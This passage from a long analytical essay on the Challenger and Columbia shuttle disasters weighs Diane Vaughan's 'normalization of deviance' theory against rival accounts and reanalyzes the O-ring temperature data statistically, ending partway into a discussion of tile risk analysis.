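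Following the rules could also make it harder to object, as Sheila Widnall, an aeronautics professor on the Columbia board, pointed out when Vaughan testified in 2003. Engineers had to support their arguments with numbers. Every safe flight supplied numbers in favor of flying, but someone worried about a new and uncertain condition usually had none. On the January 27 call, for example, Boisjoly could not quantify the danger of the cold. Vaughan argues that everyone on the call, including those who objected, followed NASA's customs and accepted a new anomaly as they had accepted earlier ones.

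### What "deviance" means

Vaughan argued that staff followed approved procedures when they decided that the O-rings' deviations from expected performance were acceptable. Many people who use her term "normalization of deviance" think instead that it means staff got used to breaking safety rules. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Columbia Magazine, winter 2025–26), for example, describes the deviations as departures from "safety protocols". Her idea of structural secrecy, which does not require anyone to be secretive, is also misread. The 2005 page on *The Challenger Launch Decision* on PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarizes the book as mentioning "a tendency toward secrecy within silos".

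Vaughan contributed to the confusion by choosing the word "deviance", which suggests wrongdoing to most readers. She added to it in 2004 by proposing that the process could help explain real misconduct, as well as how welfare agencies come to accept signs that foster families are abusing children. A manager could reasonably conclude from this that the term covers any bad habit that spreads.

The difference affects the remedy. A manager can enforce rules that staff have stopped following, but enforcement will not help if the danger grew while staff followed the rules. Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, makes a related argument against relying on punishment. The threat of punishment is supposed to deter people who weigh the consequences of breaking a rule, but it does not address how they came to see a choice as normal.

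### How the Columbia board used the theory

Vaughan ended her 1996 book by warning that NASA was again short of money and that history was repeating itself. After Columbia broke up in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted a chapter of its report to comparing the accident with the loss of Challenger. The chapter opens with a section called "Echoes of Challenger", a phrase from Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries.

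The board found the same progression with foam as with O-rings. In both cases, engineers decided after the first damage that the design could tolerate it, and that decision became a precedent. They then added worse damage to an "experience base" that the board compared to an elastic waistband because it stretched to fit each new problem. They never learned why the damage was happening, but at each review NASA declared it safe to keep flying. The board argued that NASA had in effect made no one accountable by requiring everyone to sign.

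The histories of the foam and the O-rings differed. Vaughan notes in *System Effects* that NASA had expected some damage to the orbiter's tiles since the design stage and had budgeted for repairs, so foam damage seemed like a maintenance problem from the first flight. She also found no series of worried memos about foam like those that Boisjoly and others wrote about the O-rings. The board sometimes overstated the similarity. It wrote that NASA had demoted the booster joint to Criticality 1R before Challenger's last flight, but the Rogers Commission described a formal change from 1R to 1.

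The two cases differ most in how managers followed rules. The board found that during Columbia's flight the Mission Management Team did not meet on a regular schedule and let informal influence shape its decisions, while expecting engineers to follow protocol. Vaughan acknowledges that this was not true of Challenger. Her theory therefore fits the years of reviews that accepted foam loss better than it fits the 16 days Columbia was in orbit.

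### Was this independent confirmation?

The board did not reach Vaughan's conclusions on its own, so its agreement with her is weaker evidence for them. Vaughan (2006) writes in *NASA Revisited* that the board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, read her book two weeks after the accident and recommended it to his colleagues. The three chapters he planned on the accident's social causes matched the three parts of her theory. She testified in April, joined the staff that summer, and wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents.

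The board had its own evidence and was not simply repeating her argument. All 13 members reviewed her chapter line by line for four hours. When she first met the investigators in Houston, they were already comparing foam with other technical problems from the same period that had led NASA to halt launches. This was a valuable check because they were asking why NASA had accepted one problem and fixed another.

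In April, Vaughan had found no evidence that schedule pressure directly affected the decisions about Columbia. She listed this as a difference from Challenger but still thought her theory explained the accident. When an investigator later sent in evidence that the schedule had influenced those decisions, Vaughan wrote that the "missing link was no longer missing". If the theory fit the accident both with and without that link, the discovery did less to confirm it than she suggests.

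The foam history is best treated as a second case that resembles the first in many ways. The photographs, review slides and e-mails are independent of Vaughan, but the board already had her theory in mind when it interpreted them.

### Were any rules broken?

At the commission's hearings, members asked Mulloy more than once why he would "waive" a launch constraint, as though he had ignored it. Vaughan replies that a waiver at NASA was a signed document allowing an exception after an extra review. She considers Mulloy's six waivers evidence that he followed procedure. She is right about what the word meant, and some commission members seem to have misunderstood it.

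Her broader claim, that "rules were not violated", is too strong. The Rogers Commission found that projects had to report launch constraints to Level II, and Marshall did not report this one. Showing that Mulloy could properly sign a waiver does not answer that finding, which concerns whom he had to tell.

It is also doubtful that the waivers met Marshall's written standard, which was stricter than the test Mulloy applied. Vaughan's description of a constraint leaves the matter unclear. She writes that NASA imposed one when an issue was serious enough to justify not launching, but a few sentences later she writes that its purpose was to ensure an extra review, not to halt flights.

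Marshall's failure to report the constraint cannot explain the earlier approvals, because Marshall imposed it in July 1985 and Level I had already accepted O-ring erosion in March 1984. Vaughan can therefore still argue that NASA came to accept the danger without anyone breaking a rule. Her argument is weaker for the six flights after July 1985. Structural secrecy describes information that gets lost because of how an organization works, but NASA had a channel for reporting the constraint and Marshall did not use it.

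Similarly, the House committee was unsure whether Reinartz broke NASA's policy on flight readiness. He believed the teleconference had settled the matter, which fits Vaughan's account of people who thought they were following the rules but does not show that they were.

### Culture or power

Charles Perrow, a sociologist known for arguing that accidents are inevitable in some complex systems, did not think Challenger was one of those accidents. In the afterword to the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents*, he criticized Vaughan for explaining the accident through culture rather than power. The best evidence for his view is the teleconference, where Thiokol's managers made the final decision without their engineers. Boisjoly and Thompson did not share their managers' view of the risk, but they lacked the authority to stop the launch.

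Vaughan can reply that managers had little to overrule before the night of January 27, 1986, since even Boisjoly had accepted that flights should continue during the repair work. Perrow's explanation is stronger for that night but weaker than Vaughan's for the approvals of the previous two years.

The two explanations also have more in common than the argument suggests. In Vaughan's account, engineers learn early to accept their employers' goals, so their employers' power has already affected what they consider reasonable. One engineer told government investigators that he should have done everything he could to stop the launch, but that he was "not of that grade structure". He was describing both what he believed about his place and who actually had authority. In *System Effects*, Vaughan herself faults the Rogers Commission for not mentioning the power that managers had over engineers.

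Silbey (2009), another sociologist, argues more generally that researchers who explain accidents by culture often don't specify how culture makes an outcome safe or unsafe. Silbey also points out that talk of "safety culture" spread while governments were weakening regulation, unions and the right to sue, which had all made industry safer. The first criticism applies less to Vaughan than to most, because she traces particular decisions and links NASA's habits to its budget. But people who borrow only the phrase "normalization of deviance" usually leave out both the decisions and the budget.

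### Puppets

Before publishing the book, Vaughan sent the manuscript to the people she had interviewed at NASA and its contractors. They corrected details, but only Boisjoly objected to the interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

The others' approval is weak support for the theory, since the theory cleared many of them of misconduct. Boisjoly had less to gain from it. He and the managers who rejected his advice had all made choices that night, and he thought that Vaughan's account left no room for those choices. She has since written that both accidents were preventable, which means that people could have acted differently. The Columbia board also insisted that individuals remain responsible for their actions. Neither statement establishes how much blame a manager deserves for following a custom that nearly everyone else accepted.

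Some participants' accounts may also be unreliable. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of the case by the consultancy Aerossurance, mentions that Allan McDonald's memoir describes untruthful behavior by some NASA and Thiokol staff after the accident. This is a bigger problem for Vaughan's account of what people believed than for her history of what they approved, because NASA and Thiokol prepared the review charts before the accident.

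### What would count against the theory

The record supports Vaughan's claim that engineers and managers accepted the risk together, since it contains no formal request from engineers to ground the shuttle in 1984 or 1985 that managers refused. It also shows that reviewers stopped comparing each damaged ring with the original design, as she argues when she says that each approval became the baseline for the next.

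The evidence gives Vaughan's theory less support on how worried people were. Concern grew in 1985, though one might expect it to fade if the danger were becoming normal. Thiokol produced its most detailed analysis after 51-C, Marshall imposed the constraint after 51-B, and Boisjoly wrote his memo that July. Vaughan acknowledges the increasing concern and argues that the belief in acceptable risk survived it. Her theory is therefore better supported as an account of what NASA officially accepted than of how safe engineers thought the shuttle was.

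The hardest part of Vaughan's theory to test is her explanation of which warnings people overlook. NASA stopped launches for wiring faults and for cracked metal balls in a strut assembly, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board explained that these were strong signals, clearly linked to the loss of a shuttle. But the board also called the scorching on 51-C a strong signal that NASA "redefined" as weak. If researchers judge the strength of a signal by how NASA responded, the theory cannot be proved wrong. In a fairer test, engineers who did not know what happened next would rate a large set of anomalies from the original reports, and researchers would then check whether NASA had stopped flying for the ones rated as clear dangers. If it had stopped just as often for the ambiguous ones, that would count against Vaughan's explanation. The board's investigators made a similar comparison,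 but they already knew that foam was the problem NASA should have fixed.

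## The view that accepting anomalies was ordinary engineering

Several scholars have made parts of an argument that Vaughan and the official inquiries over-explained NASA's decisions. No machine as complicated as the shuttle performs exactly as its designers predicted, so someone always has to decide which anomalies to accept. According to this argument, NASA's reviewers did what any engineers do with a new machine, and their decisions about O-rings and foam look like errors mainly because everyone now knows which anomalies led to disaster.

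### The argument

Every flight gave reviewers far more anomalies than they could fix. More than 700 shuttle parts were classed as able to destroy the vehicle if they failed, and orbiters returned with an average of 143 hits on their tiles. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, an essay on the sociology of technological failure, Downer (2010) argues that no complex system runs without small deviations. Valves stick, fuses blow and something blocks a warning light from view. Engineers cannot eliminate all these faults, so they build systems that tolerate them.

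NASA could not have run a space program if it had stopped for every anomaly. No shuttle mission met the rule against debris from the external tank. If managers had enforced that rule literally, the shuttle would not have flown again after its first flight in April 1981 until someone found a way to keep all the foam on the tank.

Reviewers therefore had to decide which anomalies were worth stopping for without knowing the outcome. Usually nothing bad followed. By the start of 2003, orbiters had returned with roughly 16,000 hits on their tiles, and none had destroyed a shuttle.

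When an accepted anomaly destroys a vehicle, investigators reconstruct its history and find memos, early warnings and a series of approvals. They rarely do the same for the harmless anomalies that engineers accepted at the same meetings, so they cannot say whether those histories look different. The Rogers Commission made this mistake when it read "acceptable risk" on the booster charts without requesting the charts for other parts.

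### The files nobody opens

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose a program accepts 1,000 anomalies over its lifetime and five of them later cause serious harm. The table sorts all 1,000 in two ways, by whether an engineer had objected in writing and by whether anyone knew the cause.

| When the program accepted the anomaly | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
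| An engineer had objected | 4 | 796 | 0.5% |
| No engineer had objected | 1 | 199 | 0.5% |
| Nobody knew the cause | 4 | 196 | 2% |
| Engineers knew the cause | 1 | 799 | 0.125% |

Engineers in this program object to most anomalies, and their objections do not help predict which ones will do harm. Harm is 16 times as likely, however, when the cause is unknown. An investigator who opens only the five harmful files will miss this difference, because four contain a written objection and four involve an unknown cause, so both will look like warnings that managers ignored. Seeing the difference requires opening the other 995 files as well.

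Defenders of NASA's reviews can't use the same numbers to show that any particular decision to accept an anomaly was reasonable. A manager who accepted an anomaly with an unknown cause would see it end harmlessly 98 percent of the time. Accepting it would still be a terrible decision if the possible harm was the loss of a crew and a few weeks of testing could have reduced the risk.

The choice of cases also matters. Nearly all of the 16,000 tile hits came from small debris, so they offer little reassurance about what a large piece of a bipod ramp might do.

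### A familiar kind of disagreement

In the chapter *The naked launch*, the sociologists Collins and Pinch (2014, first published 1998) reject the popular story that managers gave in to schedule pressure and approved a launch they knew to be risky. They think it is easy to pick out heroes and villains afterwards and much harder to imagine the uncertainty people faced at the time. In the introduction to *The Golem at Large*, the book that contains the chapter, they compare new technology to research at the frontier of science, because both depend on skill and involve the uncertainty that comes with it.

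The dispute over how far the booster joint opened is a good example. The Society Pages, in an essay based largely on the chapter, explains that repeated tests gave inconsistent results, and that NASA and Thiokol each considered its own method of measuring the gap more scientific. The engineers had also worked on the seals long enough to grow comfortable with the problem, and they were reluctant to start a new design that would have its own problems. Boisjoly had joined Thiokol several years after the project began, which made it easier for him to see the joint differently.

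Collins and Pinch see the teleconference before Challenger's launch as ordinary engineering practice. Marshall's engineers had a reputation for rigor, and they thought it was their job to keep contractors honest by trying to find flaws in their analyses. Mulloy and Hardy attacked Thiokol's case for waiting as they would have attacked any other. Thiokol's argument was also unfamiliar, because nobody had previously asked Marshall to let temperature decide whether to launch. The participants were used to "dissenting engineering opinions", and this time one opinion prevailed over another.

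Marshall's habit of challenging contractors' analyses helps correct the idea that its managers simply refused to listen. But this habit protects the crew only when the contractor is arguing that its hardware is safe. On January 27 Thiokol was arguing the opposite, so the habit favored a launch. Four Thiokol managers then made the decision among themselves after their engineers had failed to persuade them, and it is hard to describe that as one technical opinion defeating another.

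The engineers do not seem to have regarded it as a routine argument. Michigan Public (2026) describes the lingering guilt of some who "fought like hell to stop that launch". Memories recorded forty years later can also be shaped by hindsight, so Thiokol's first recommendation not to launch is better evidence, because it was made before anyone knew the outcome.

Collins and Pinch go too far when they write that the technical cause of the Challenger accident was still not absolutely certain. Other factors may have contributed, but hot gas did burn through the joint. They are also asking for the absolute certainty that they tell critics not to demand of engineers.

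### Reasonable beliefs that turn out to be wrong

Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of fuselage while flying between Hawaiian islands on April 28, 1988. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had designed the skin to prevent such a large tear. Metal straps divided it into ten-inch panels, and a tear was supposed to stop at a strap and let the air out gently. The design could tolerate a crack up to 40 inches long.

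Boeing's engineers had driven two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open safely. They had also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they expected from the aircraft, and found no major cracks. But the test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued, whereas the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and salt water had crept in where the glue had failed. Tiny cracks beside a row of rivets suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop.

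The tests had missed the danger because the engineers used the theory of metal fatigue they were testing to choose which conditions to reproduce. They could not reproduce every condition, and they could not tell which omission mattered. Downer calls the result an "epistemic accident", an accident caused by a well-founded assumption that proves wrong. He argues that some failures of a single part are unavoidable because no test can include everything that might matter. Charles Perrow had argued that better testing and inspection should prevent such failures, and that only unlucky combinations of small faults were unavoidable.

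Downer (2019) suggests in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* that Challenger could be such a case. He argues that Vaughan's history supports a different interpretation from her own. If a complex machine always departs from predictions in many small ways, engineers cannot know in advance which departure is dangerous.

Some of the O-ring history fits this description, since Thiokol's erosion limit did not account for a ring that had not yet seated. But Boeing's tests had agreed with its theory, while tests and flights had contradicted Thiokol's theory several times by the end of 1985.

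Downer accepts a similar objection about Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, which a tsunami overwhelmed in 2011. The plant's flood defenses reflected the best seismology available when engineers designed them, but he concedes that the accident is a weaker example if we expect operators to reassess a plant when the science changes. NASA held a review before every flight to make this sort of reassessment.

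The foam strike on Columbia's wing fits the idea even less well. Boeing's engineers knew they had not tested foam of that size, whereas the problem in Aloha 243 was an assumption nobody had thought to question.

Downer also argues that epistemic accidents are more likely in highly innovative machines. Airliners are reliable partly because manufacturers change their designs slowly and have learned from decades of fatal crashes. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft took fifty years or more. The shuttle had been flying for less than five years when Challenger was lost. Its newness makes an unpleasant surprise easier to forgive, but it was also a reason for reviewers to take each surprise more seriously.

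### Fine-tuning until something breaks

The management scholars Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, describe an equally ordinary but more worrying process. Engineers and managers have different responsibilities and partly inconsistent goals, and both try to learn from experience. Repeated success and gradual acclimatization change their beliefs about the chance of succeeding again, and they keep fine-tuning the system. Starbuck and Milliken argue that this fine-tuning makes success less likely and continues until something serious goes wrong.

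An invented example shows why people might not notice a growing risk. Suppose a part has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing on each of its first five flights, and after every five flights someone makes a small saving that doubles the risk. On flights 21 to 25, the part is 16 times as likely to fail as it was at the start. There is still about an 86 percent chance that all 25 flights succeed, in which case the people who made the savings will have seen no sign that they were wrong.

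Adjustments meant to improve safety can have similar effects, as the higher pressure of the booster leak check did.

Starbuck and Milliken explain how reasonable people pursuing ordinary goals can cause a serious failure without misconduct, but their explanation is a poor excuse for the reviews. If fine-tuning normally ends in such a failure, a review that approves one small change after another without assessing their combined effect is inadequate, however common the practice is.

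### Was the Columbia board's standard too high?

Boin and Schulman (2008), in *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, point out that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board used the "high-reliability organization" as its benchmark and concluded that NASA lacked the characteristics that could have prevented the accident. Researchers, many of them at Berkeley, developed the idea by studying organizations that do dangerous work with very few failures, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control.

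One objection to comparing NASA with these organizations is that a program like the shuttle's cannot get enough practice to become reliable in the same way. Air traffic controllers do much the same work every day and can learn from each near miss. NASA launched the shuttle 113 times in 22 years and kept changing it. Its failure to match their reliability is therefore weak evidence of bad management.

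Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) add in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that this research confuses reliability with safety. The shuttle's boosters were reliable in that they worked on 24 missions in a row, but they were unsafe because their seals were burning on half of those missions.

These objections count more against the benchmark than against the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's particular criticisms. An experimental program may be unable to match an aircraft carrier's safety record, but its managers can still request a photograph of a damaged wing. The board called managers and engineers "clearly overconfident" and said the risks of human spaceflight were as high as ever and the margins as thin.

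### How ordinary were the O-rings and the foam?

The seals and the foam broke explicit requirements, but NASA waived its own requirements so often that this did little to distinguish them from many other faults. The violations alone are therefore not a very persuasive reason to think these faults were worse than ordinary imperfections.

A much stronger objection to this view is that NASA never understood what caused the O-ring damage and foam loss. Accepting a fault within a known limit is ordinary engineering. Engineers can reasonably fly with a crack, for example, if they know how fast it grows and how long it can safely get. NASA thought it had a limit of this kind for the O-rings until the damage on mission 51-B exceeded it, and by the summer of 1985 it no longer had one it could trust. Its repairs to the foam never stopped the shedding.

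Stopping for a serious fault did not end the program either. Tes' *Space shuttle Challenger* mentions that NASA grounded four shuttles for safety checks in the summer of 2002. Months later, NASA declined to classify the foam loss on STS-112 as an in-flight anomaly. Someone defending the reviews could fairly answer that the grounding shows they worked when a danger was clear, but would then have to give up the claim that NASA had to choose between accepting its anomalies and not flying.

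The participants could also have waited for a warmer day to launch Challenger, without grounding the fleet. Thiokol's engineers were asking for 53°F, a temperature common in Florida. This option answers a reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Spacemen behaving badly*, who agrees that the launch looks like a mistake given the outcome but finds it unclear what the participants should have done to avoid that accusation.

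The hindsight objection is a good reason to distrust any argument that begins with the accident. But Feynman notes in his appendix to the Rogers Commission report that the review records document the arguments for accepting each flight's risks, so a reader can judge them without knowing how the flights ended. Some of these arguments were bad even at the time, as Linda Ham recognized about the foam rationale while Columbia was still in orbit. *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), an essay about the months before the Challenger accident, likewise describes the Thiokol engineers' concern about the joint as informed, rigorous and based on evidence.

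### Where this view differs from Vaughan's

Vaughan also denies that there was misconduct, but she thinks NASA's culture and structure led people to misread signs of danger. Downer places her in a tradition that began with the British sociologist Barry Turner, who found in the 1970s that unheeded warnings had preceded the disasters he studied. Downer objects that before an accident, a warning may be indistinguishable from the usual anomalies of a working machine.

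The disagreement affects what people should do about accidents. If people misread the signs, those in a better organization might read them correctly. Downer accepts that effort can make accidents much rarer, but he thinks no amount of reorganization will eliminate them. That may be a reason not to build the few technologies whose failure would be intolerable.

If Vaughan is right, someone without NASA's habits could have found the danger of the O-rings in the records NASA had before January 28, 1986. Downer's suggestion about Challenger implies that the danger would have stood out only to someone who already knew which part was going to fail.

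## Could the reviews have seen the danger in their own data?

The Rogers Commission published two graphs of O-ring damage against temperature. The first plots only the seven flights that returned with damage in a field joint, which are scattered between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The second adds the flights without damage, all of which had O-rings at 66°F or warmer. Approving Challenger's last launch was a failure of analysis if someone at NASA or Thiokol could have drawn the second graph beforehand, and at most a failure of foresight if nobody could have.

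### Four cold flights

The Rogers Commission counted erosion, blow-by and excessive heating as damage. By that count, all four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had a damaged field joint, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24, the chance that they would include all four cold ones would be 7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21, or about 1 in 300.

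That figure needs adjustment. Leaving out STS-4, a warm flight whose boosters sank, reduces the total to 23 flights and changes the odds to about 1 in 250. The commission also chose temperature, and the line between cold and warm, after it knew a shuttle had been lost on a freezing morning. It could have looked at humidity, batches of putty or the number of times a case had been reused. An investigator who checks ten irrelevant factors has about a 3 percent chance of finding at least one coincidence as unlikely as 1 in 300.

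Thiokol had named cold as a factor in February 1985, which weakens this objection. Its engineers got the idea from flight 51-C, so a fairer test leaves it out. The table shows this count and some others, all based on the commission's list of flights and test firings.

| What is counted | Cold, damaged | Warm, damaged | Odds of this much cold damage by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field joints, all 24 flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 | 1 in 300 |
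| Without STS-4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 1 in 250 |
| Without STS-4 and 51-C | 3 of 3 | 3 of 19 | 1 in 77 |
| Without STS-4, ignoring rings that were only heated | 3 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 1 in 25 |
| Without STS-4, field and nozzle joints together | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | 1 in 9 |
| Without STS-4, field joints, adding ground firings | 4 of 12 | 3 of 22 | 1 in 6 |

Hot gas damaged nozzle joints so often in warm weather that including them nearly removes the link between cold and joint damage. But there was good reason to leave them out because, as Thiokol and Marshall had told headquarters in August 1985, the nozzle joint's second seal was dependable, unlike the field joint's.

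The ground firings are harder to dismiss. Eight of Thiokol's eleven test motors fired at 61°F or below, and none had damage in a field joint. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues explain in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002) that engineers considered a ground firing harsher than a launch, because the motor lay on its side, sagged out of round and shook against its restraints for the full two-minute burn. But each firing tested only one motor, while a shuttle flew with two. The commission's list also gives no leak-check pressure for the test motors, so their putty may not have had the holes that leak checks left in flight motors.

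A reviewer in January 1986 could therefore have found a strong pattern or a weak one. The pattern was strongest for the joint that mattered most, and it would have been a good reason to wait for a warmer day, though not proof that cold was the cause.

### What cold did to the rubber

Thiokol also had experimental evidence of why cold might matter. In early 1985, after 51-C, Arnold Thompson squeezed an O-ring by 0.040 inch between two metal plates and brought the assembly to a chosen temperature. He then pulled the plates apart by 0.030 inch at two inches a minute, somewhat more slowly than the joint opened in flight. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended.

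The joint had far less time than that to seal. Thiokol thought the second O-ring had only a slight chance of holding if the first failed between 0.33 and 0.6 seconds after ignition.

Thompson's experiment showed that cold made the ring much slower to follow the metal, but not at what temperature a joint would fail. Taken literally, his result predicted leaks on warm days too, yet most joints at about 75°F had sealed. In a real motor, gas pressure pushed the ring into the gap, and his plates had no such pressure.

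Brian Russell sent these results to Marshall on August 9, 1985, ten days before the headquarters briefing. On September 10, Thiokol gave Marshall another presentation, which covered the resiliency of the second ring but, according to the Rogers Commission, did not mention temperature. By then both organizations had the finding in writing, and neither had set a minimum launch temperature for the seals.

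After the accident, investigators built small test rigs that reproduced the pressure and movement in a joint. The Rogers Commission reports that with a starting gap of 0.004 inch, the average in the joint that failed on Challenger, the ring did not seal at 25°F and sealed consistently only from 55°F. With a gap of 0.020 inch, it usually sealed even at 25°F. A narrow gap was worse because it squashed the ring until the ring filled its groove, so gas could not get behind the ring and push it into place. Cold rubber was slower than warm rubber to spring back as the joint opened.

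The size of the gap varied from joint to joint and changed after assembly, so two launches at the same temperature could have gone quite differently. That may be one reason the flight record looked so erratic.

### The leak check as a rival explanation

Engineers already had good evidence for another explanation of the damage. The leak check before launch could blow holes in the putty that protected the O-rings. In April 1984 Russell concluded that raising the pressure of the check might increase the chance of erosion. John Miller at Marshall had earlier called the check's effect on the putty an urgent concern.

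The nozzle joints fit this explanation well. The Rogers Commission found damage on 12 percent of flights when the leak check used 50 pounds per square inch, 56 percent at 100 pounds and 88 percent at 200. (The commission's list of flights shows damage on five of the eight flights at 100 pounds, or 63 percent.) Most of the flights at 200 pounds were warm, so cold cannot account for the increase. A commission member asked Mulloy whether he had been concerned that his leak check could be causing his main problem, and Mulloy said he had.

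The putty changed over those years as well as the pressure. The original went out of production, and NASA started using a different one in the summer of 1983. Miller had warned that putty was sensitive to humidity and temperature. In March 1985 Marshall's staff were still complaining that Thiokol had not sent data they requested in December 1983 on how the leak check affected the putty.

The commission wrote that more than half of all missions had field-joint erosion or blow-by after the pressure went up to 200 pounds, but its list shows damage on six of 15, or 40 percent. Those six include all four of the cold flights, so separating the flights by temperature as well as pressure gives a clearer picture.

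| Leak-check pressure on field joints | Cold flights damaged | Warm flights damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or 100 pounds | No cold flights | 1 of 8 |
| 200 pounds | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |

The higher pressure made little difference to the field joints on warm flights, but temperature made a large difference on flights checked at 200 pounds. The odds of getting that result by chance are about 1 in 90. The leak check therefore explains the nozzle damage much better than the field-joint damage. But no shuttle had flown cold after a check at the lower pressure, so nobody could tell whether cold would have damaged the field joints without the extra holes in the putty.

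This is the best evidence for Downer's view that the warning was hard to read. Engineers who blamed the leak check were right about the joint that was damaged most often, which gave them a reason to stop looking for another cause. Still, NASA could have separated the two causes with a four-cell table, using information it already had.

### Estimating the risk at 31°F

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley asked what the flight record could have predicted for Challenger's launch. They used the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered. Each flight had six primary O-rings in its field joints, and nine of the 138 rings had been damaged.

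They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. If *p* is the probability that a given ring is damaged and *T* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the fitted equation is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*T*

Each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12 percent. The equation gives each ring a 5 percent chance of damage at 70°F, 26 percent at 53°F and 82 percent at 31°F. At 31°F, that would mean damage to about five of the six rings. The effect of temperature was statistically significant, since chance alone would produce an effect at least as large about 1 percent of the time.

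The estimate for 31°F is very uncertain because no shuttle had flown with its O-rings below 53°F. A standard 95 percent interval runs from about 16 to 99 percent. The count of damaged rings is also debatable. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data*, a set of worked examples, notes that two textbooks print different versions of the data, apparently because they count slightly different things.

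A damaged ring did not necessarily destroy a shuttle, so the three statisticians also estimated the chance of a catastrophic failure in a field joint. They put it at 13 percent or more at 31°F and about 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F. Even 2 percent is alarming for a vehicle with a crew. By their estimate, Challenger would still more likely than not have survived a launch at 31°F, and managers could have taken its safe return as evidence that cold did not matter.

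Nobody at NASA was making estimates of this kind in 1986. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, write that a few small studies had tried to calculate the shuttle's risk before Challenger, but that NASA had required the analysts to use its experts' opinions as data. The experts, whose opinions took the place of the flight record, put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis to support it. The resulting estimate of the chance of losing a shuttle was about one in several thousand. A later analysis based on the near misses before Challenger suggested that NASA could have estimated a much higher risk.

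### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, who writes about the visual display of data, blamed the engineers in his 1997 book *Visual Explanations*. He examined the 13 charts Thiokol prepared for the teleconference the night before the launch. None compared damage with temperature for every flight. They gave temperatures for only two launches, 51-C at 53°F and 61-A at 75°F, and both had blow-by, so it was easy to reply that blow-by happened in warm weather too.

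Tufte drew the chart he thought the engineers should have used. He gave each flight a damage score weighted by severity (11 for 51-C, 4 for 61-A) and plotted the scores against temperature, with the forecast for Challenger far to the left. With the right chart or table, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather." The software designer Tog agrees in *From Tog on Software Design* that Tufte's chart would have saved the crew.

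Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn it because they had calculated O-ring temperatures for only those two flights. In September 1985, Boisjoly, one of the paper's four authors, had asked for the air temperatures at earlier launches and other data that might explain the damage, but he received none of it. If this is right, the commission was also too generous when it wrote that managers had compared all the damaged flights by temperature, because the managers' charts gave temperatures for only two.

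This is a good defense of the engineers but not of the reviews. NASA knew the weather at each of its launches, and Thiokol knew how to estimate a ring's temperature because it had done so twice. The reviews were supposed to bring together what they knew, but an engineer who asked for launch temperatures four months before the accident did not get them.

Robison and colleagues also think that Tufte plotted the wrong thing. His score combines erosion, heating and blow-by, but the engineers mainly feared that a cold ring would not seal at all, which blow-by would indicate. On 51-C, the grease behind two rings was jet black, over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. On 61-A, the 75°F flight, it was light gray, over arcs of 30 to 40 degrees. That made 61-A a much weaker counterexample than it appeared, and Thiokol could have shown this with photographs alone.

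Their third objection is that Tufte mixed two kinds of temperature. His figure for 51-C is the calculated temperature of the rings after several freezing nights, while the air at launch was 64°F. They believe his figures for most other flights are air temperatures. If so, and 51-C were plotted at 64°F, the same four damaged flights would still be the four coldest. The commission's comparison would still hold, but Tufte's steep curve would not, because the flight with the worst damage would become the warmest of the four.

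Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, and parts of the paper do not match the record. It says the engineers argued in August 1985 against flying until the joint was fixed, and lost, but the briefing papers from that month recommend continuing to fly. It also places the 0.171-inch erosion of a nozzle ring on 61-A, but this happened on 51-B. On the central point, however, Tufte seems to have assumed that the engineers had data they did not have.

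A more basic reason to doubt that the chart would have stopped the launch is that managers had been accepting damage since March 1984, and every damaged flight on the chart had come back. The chart would have shown that damage was very likely at 31°F, but to change their minds, someone would have had to show that cold could keep an eroded ring from sealing the joint. Thompson's experiment and the black grease on 51-C were better evidence of that than any plot of damage scores. Boisjoly presented both kinds of concern that night, and his managers still overruled him.

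### What NASA's debris records showed

In Columbia's case, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analysis specialist at Stanford University, and her graduate student Paul Fischbeck had analyzed the records more than a decade before the accident. NASA invited Paté-Cornell in 1988 to study some part of the shuttle. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, she recalls that she chose the heat-resistant tiles because astronauts and the head of mission safety were worried about them.

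They divided the orbiter's surface into zones. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1994), in *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, explain that they estimated four probabilities for each zone:

1. that a tile would come off, because debris hit it or because it was badly glued
2. that its neighbors would follow, since the gap disturbed the flow of air
3. that heat would burn through the aluminum under a gap of that size
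4. that the burn-through would disable something the orbiter could not fly without

Multiplying these gives the risk from each zone. In an invented example, if a zone loses a patch of tiles once in 100 flights, the loss leads to a burn-through one time in ten, and half of the burn-throughs there are fatal, damage there will destroy one orbiter in 2,000 flights. A hot area with nothing vital behind it might matter less than a cooler one over the hydraulic lines.

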